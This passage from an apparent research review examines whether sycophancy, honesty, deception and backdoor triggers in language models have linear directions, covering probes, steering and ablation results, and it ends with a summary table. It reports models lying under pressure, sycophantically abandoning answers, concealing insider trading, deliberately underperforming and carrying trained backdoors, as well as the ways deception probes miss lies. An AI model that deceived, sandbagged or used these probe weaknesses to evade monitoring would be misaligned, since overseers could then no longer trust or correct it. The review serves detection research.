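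A test with multi-turn conversations gave mixed results. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in to the user 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the sycophantic and genuine directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 changes per conversation respectively.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the subspace for each behaviour from the activations. That behaviour's direction then stopped identifying it, which is nearly guaranteed because the score is a projection onto something the researchers had removed. In later layers, the directions for the other behaviours still identified them, which is evidence that the signals can be decoded separately. The researchers did not test whether removing the subspace stops a model from being sycophantic.

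The case for treating praise separately is stronger, although the praise examples were synthetic and the realistic benchmarks contained no praise. A vector derived from mixed examples can still steer both praise and agreement because it overlaps with the directions for both. The sycophancy persona vector may be such a blend. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* also describes work by Genadi and colleagues (2026). Their probes detected sycophancy in several parts of a model, but the probe direction steered the model poorly, so the evidence for that direction shows only that sycophancy can be decoded from it.

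### Truth and the tendency to tell it

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses this distinction, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for it by first eliciting a model's belief without pressure and then giving the model a reason to say something else. Highly capable models tended to be right on over 70% of the belief questions, but no model was explicitly honest under pressure more than 46% of the time. *The MASK Benchmark* attributes higher honesty scores to design and fine-tuning rather than to capability alone. Developers aim for honesty, but comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training produces it.

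A truth direction can be identical in an honest model and a dishonest one. As an illustration, let t be the projection of a statement's activation onto a truth direction, and suppose that

log-odds of asserting the statement = k·t + b

An honest speaker has a positive k and prefers true statements, a liar has a negative k, and a novelist who ignores truth has a k near zero. All three can represent truth equally well, and the liar needs to. The disposition is the link k, which depends on the weights and the context, while a truth probe measures only t. Changing t does not make a model more honest. For example, Du and colleagues steered a model into calling false statements true, which is an error rather than a gain in honesty.

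Truth directions also fail to detect some lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and events in fiction. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes transferred well between these kinds but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer for the user's. A probe trained on all the datasets worked on all of them. Poor transfer between two datasets therefore does not prove that they share no direction.

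The gap was smaller before post-training. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. After post-training, then, the models represented sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but it could equally be a result of training that made them more sycophantic.

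They also steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These shifts change the odds by about 5% and 7%, too little to turn many wrong answers into right ones. The general direction detects truth well across many subjects, but there is no sign that steering with it makes the model more truthful.

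### What deception probes detect

Deception probes are meant to detect an intention to mislead rather than whether a statement is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the influential version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The model reads the same statement under a system prompt that describes either an honest or a deceptive person, and a linear classifier learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model was given. The classifier ignores the last five tokens of the statement so that it cannot rely on whether the completed statement is true.

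This probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tasks in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test. It also flagged some honest answers, and later work found that such probes often react to fiction and role play.

The choice of the two prompts strongly affects what the probe learns. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, and the prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer and the training statements each accounted for less than 3%. Across ten deception datasets, the mean AUROC was 0.689 with the default prompts and 0.721 with the best single alternative. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this selection used the test results, so the figure overstates the performance a developer could expect on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

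The probes may detect the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that Gemma 3 models answered correctly in 29–41% of the examples where the prompt told them to lie. The probe detected these failed lies about as accurately as the successful ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. *Representations in Motion* (2026) likewise finds that failed and successful lies are similar along a direction that separates honest from deceptive instructions. Such a direction cannot show whether a model tends to lie when nobody tells it to.

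Transfer between kinds of deception is also poor. In the largest Gemma model, Kumar's probe for instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples from MASK, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Kumar argues against a single deception direction, partly because the axis along which activations vary most gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80. That is weak evidence, because an ordinary linear probe is also a single direction and scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The poor transfer is better evidence against a shared direction, though Ying and colleagues' joint probe is a reason to be cautious about that evidence too.

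Probes can also detect a single kind of deception from many directions. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and searched again. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. This rules out a unique decodable direction, but only a few of them may affect the model's output.

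### Identical words and false alarms

Because wording can reveal a lie, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared lies and honest replies with identical wording. Llama 3.3 70B replied "I do not know the answer." to questions about hazardous subjects. The reply was a lie for 78 questions whose answers the model had been shown to know, and honest for 112 others. Directions computed from deceptive and honest role play scored between 0.712 and 0.721 on these replies, lower than the best 2.5% of random directions, which scored above 0.733. On less controlled data, the role-play directions had mostly tracked the words of a denial.

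The researchers then built a knowledge direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the random range in both. It barely exceeded that range in Qwen and fell within it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so some of the signal may come from the questions' subject matter. The direction also measures whether the model knows the answer, which is necessary for lying about it but equally true when the model answers correctly.

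A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most lies when false alarms must be rare. One probe in *The Geometry of Lies* had an AUROC of 0.936 on answers about hazardous knowledge, but caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 18.9% of cases when it flagged 1% of neutral turns. If similar rates held for 10,000 conversations, 10 of them deceptive, the probe would catch about two and raise about 100 false alarms. The *AgentDecept* probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts from Gemini, so it can detect signs of falsification in a text but cannot measure a disposition inside Gemini.

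Steering experiments give some causal evidence that honesty is represented linearly. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) spreads a steering vector over many layers, with the strength following a bell curve. In six of seven models, this raised honesty on MASK more than steering at a single layer. Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama along a deceptive role-play direction in 27 scenarios where the model had a reason to hide a fact. Its average disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20, and two random directions had no such effect. But the answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may control a role that includes lying. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because one AI system judged all the answers.

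### Hidden goals and trained triggers

Researchers trained the hidden behaviours in these experiments into the models. The simplest kind is a backdoor, which is activated by a trigger in the prompt. A probe might detect the trigger even in a model that never learned the behaviour. As a precaution for difference-in-means probes, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes including false triggers that contain only the last word of the real one.

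Al Zami and colleagues used a stronger control, in which the original model read the fine-tuned model's transcripts. If the original model's activations separate the lies as well as the fine-tuned model's do, the signal comes from the text and isn't evidence of a trained disposition. With models trained to answer falsely after a trigger, either the original model could already separate the cases or the knowledge direction did no better than random directions.

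Another model had learned to hide that it knew the user's gender. In the Llama version, the knowledge direction scored 0.861, compared with 0.629 when the original model read the same transcripts, so fine-tuning had added a readable signal. But random directions did almost as well, reaching 0.824. In the Mistral version, the knowledge direction scored 0.440, worse than chance. This is weak evidence for a linear trace of hidden knowledge in one model, and the knowledge is again only part of the disposition to hide it.

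Al Zami and colleagues report that Cooney and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to lie often do not hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. Training may have only taught them to give a false answer, so a probe that finds no lie in one of these models could be correct.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searches for triggers by looking for unusual differences between models' activations. For a backdoor linked to Harry Potter, the related prompts stood out sharply among 518 groups. The signal appeared within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts without the trigger, so it can reveal a change from training before the conditional behaviour is stable. When the researchers also trained the model to avoid detection, the backdoor became difficult to learn, which suggests that the signal is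 closely tied to the backdoor. But an unusual difference near a trigger does not identify a direction that produces the behaviour. The constant vectors that Wang, Engels and colleagues trained are stronger evidence of such a direction because they reproduced backdoor behaviour.

A hidden goal also differs from a trigger, which connects one kind of prompt to one kind of response. A model with a hidden goal should pursue it by different means in different tasks, so a direction for the goal would have to change the model's behavior in all these tasks together without making it less competent. Detecting a secret or a false answer falls far short of showing this.

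### The six tests applied

The table applies the six tests to these dispositions. Corrigibility here means stated consent to correction.

| Test | Corrigibility | Sycophantic agreement | Honesty and deception | Trained triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Yes | Yes | Yes, though probes often read the instruction | Yes, but sometimes from the text alone |
| Necessary | Not tested by ablation | Not tested by ablation | Not tested by ablation | Not tested by ablation |
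| Sufficient | Yes, most clearly in multiple choice | Yes | Yes for honesty in most models tested | Yes for constant vectors in some backdoors |
| Specific | Little effect on general knowledge, but a bias between answer letters | Partly separate from genuine agreement | Doubtful, because role and style change too | Unknown |
| General | Weaker under new prompts | Partly | Poor between kinds of deception | Little evidence |
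| Unique | Unlikely | Unknown | No for decoding, unknown for control | Unknown |

The largest gap in the evidence is whether these directions are necessary for their behaviours. The refusal result was surprising because it showed this kind of necessity. Sycophantic agreement would be a good place to start, because Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in about half of its answers to the TruthfulQA questions, leaving plenty of room for a drop. Researchers could ablate the direction at every layer and count how often the model still agrees with false claims. As controls, they could ablate random directions and measure the model's agreement with true claims. If agreement with false claims fell sharply and the controls showed no similar drop, the evidence for sycophantic agreement would be similar to that for refusal.
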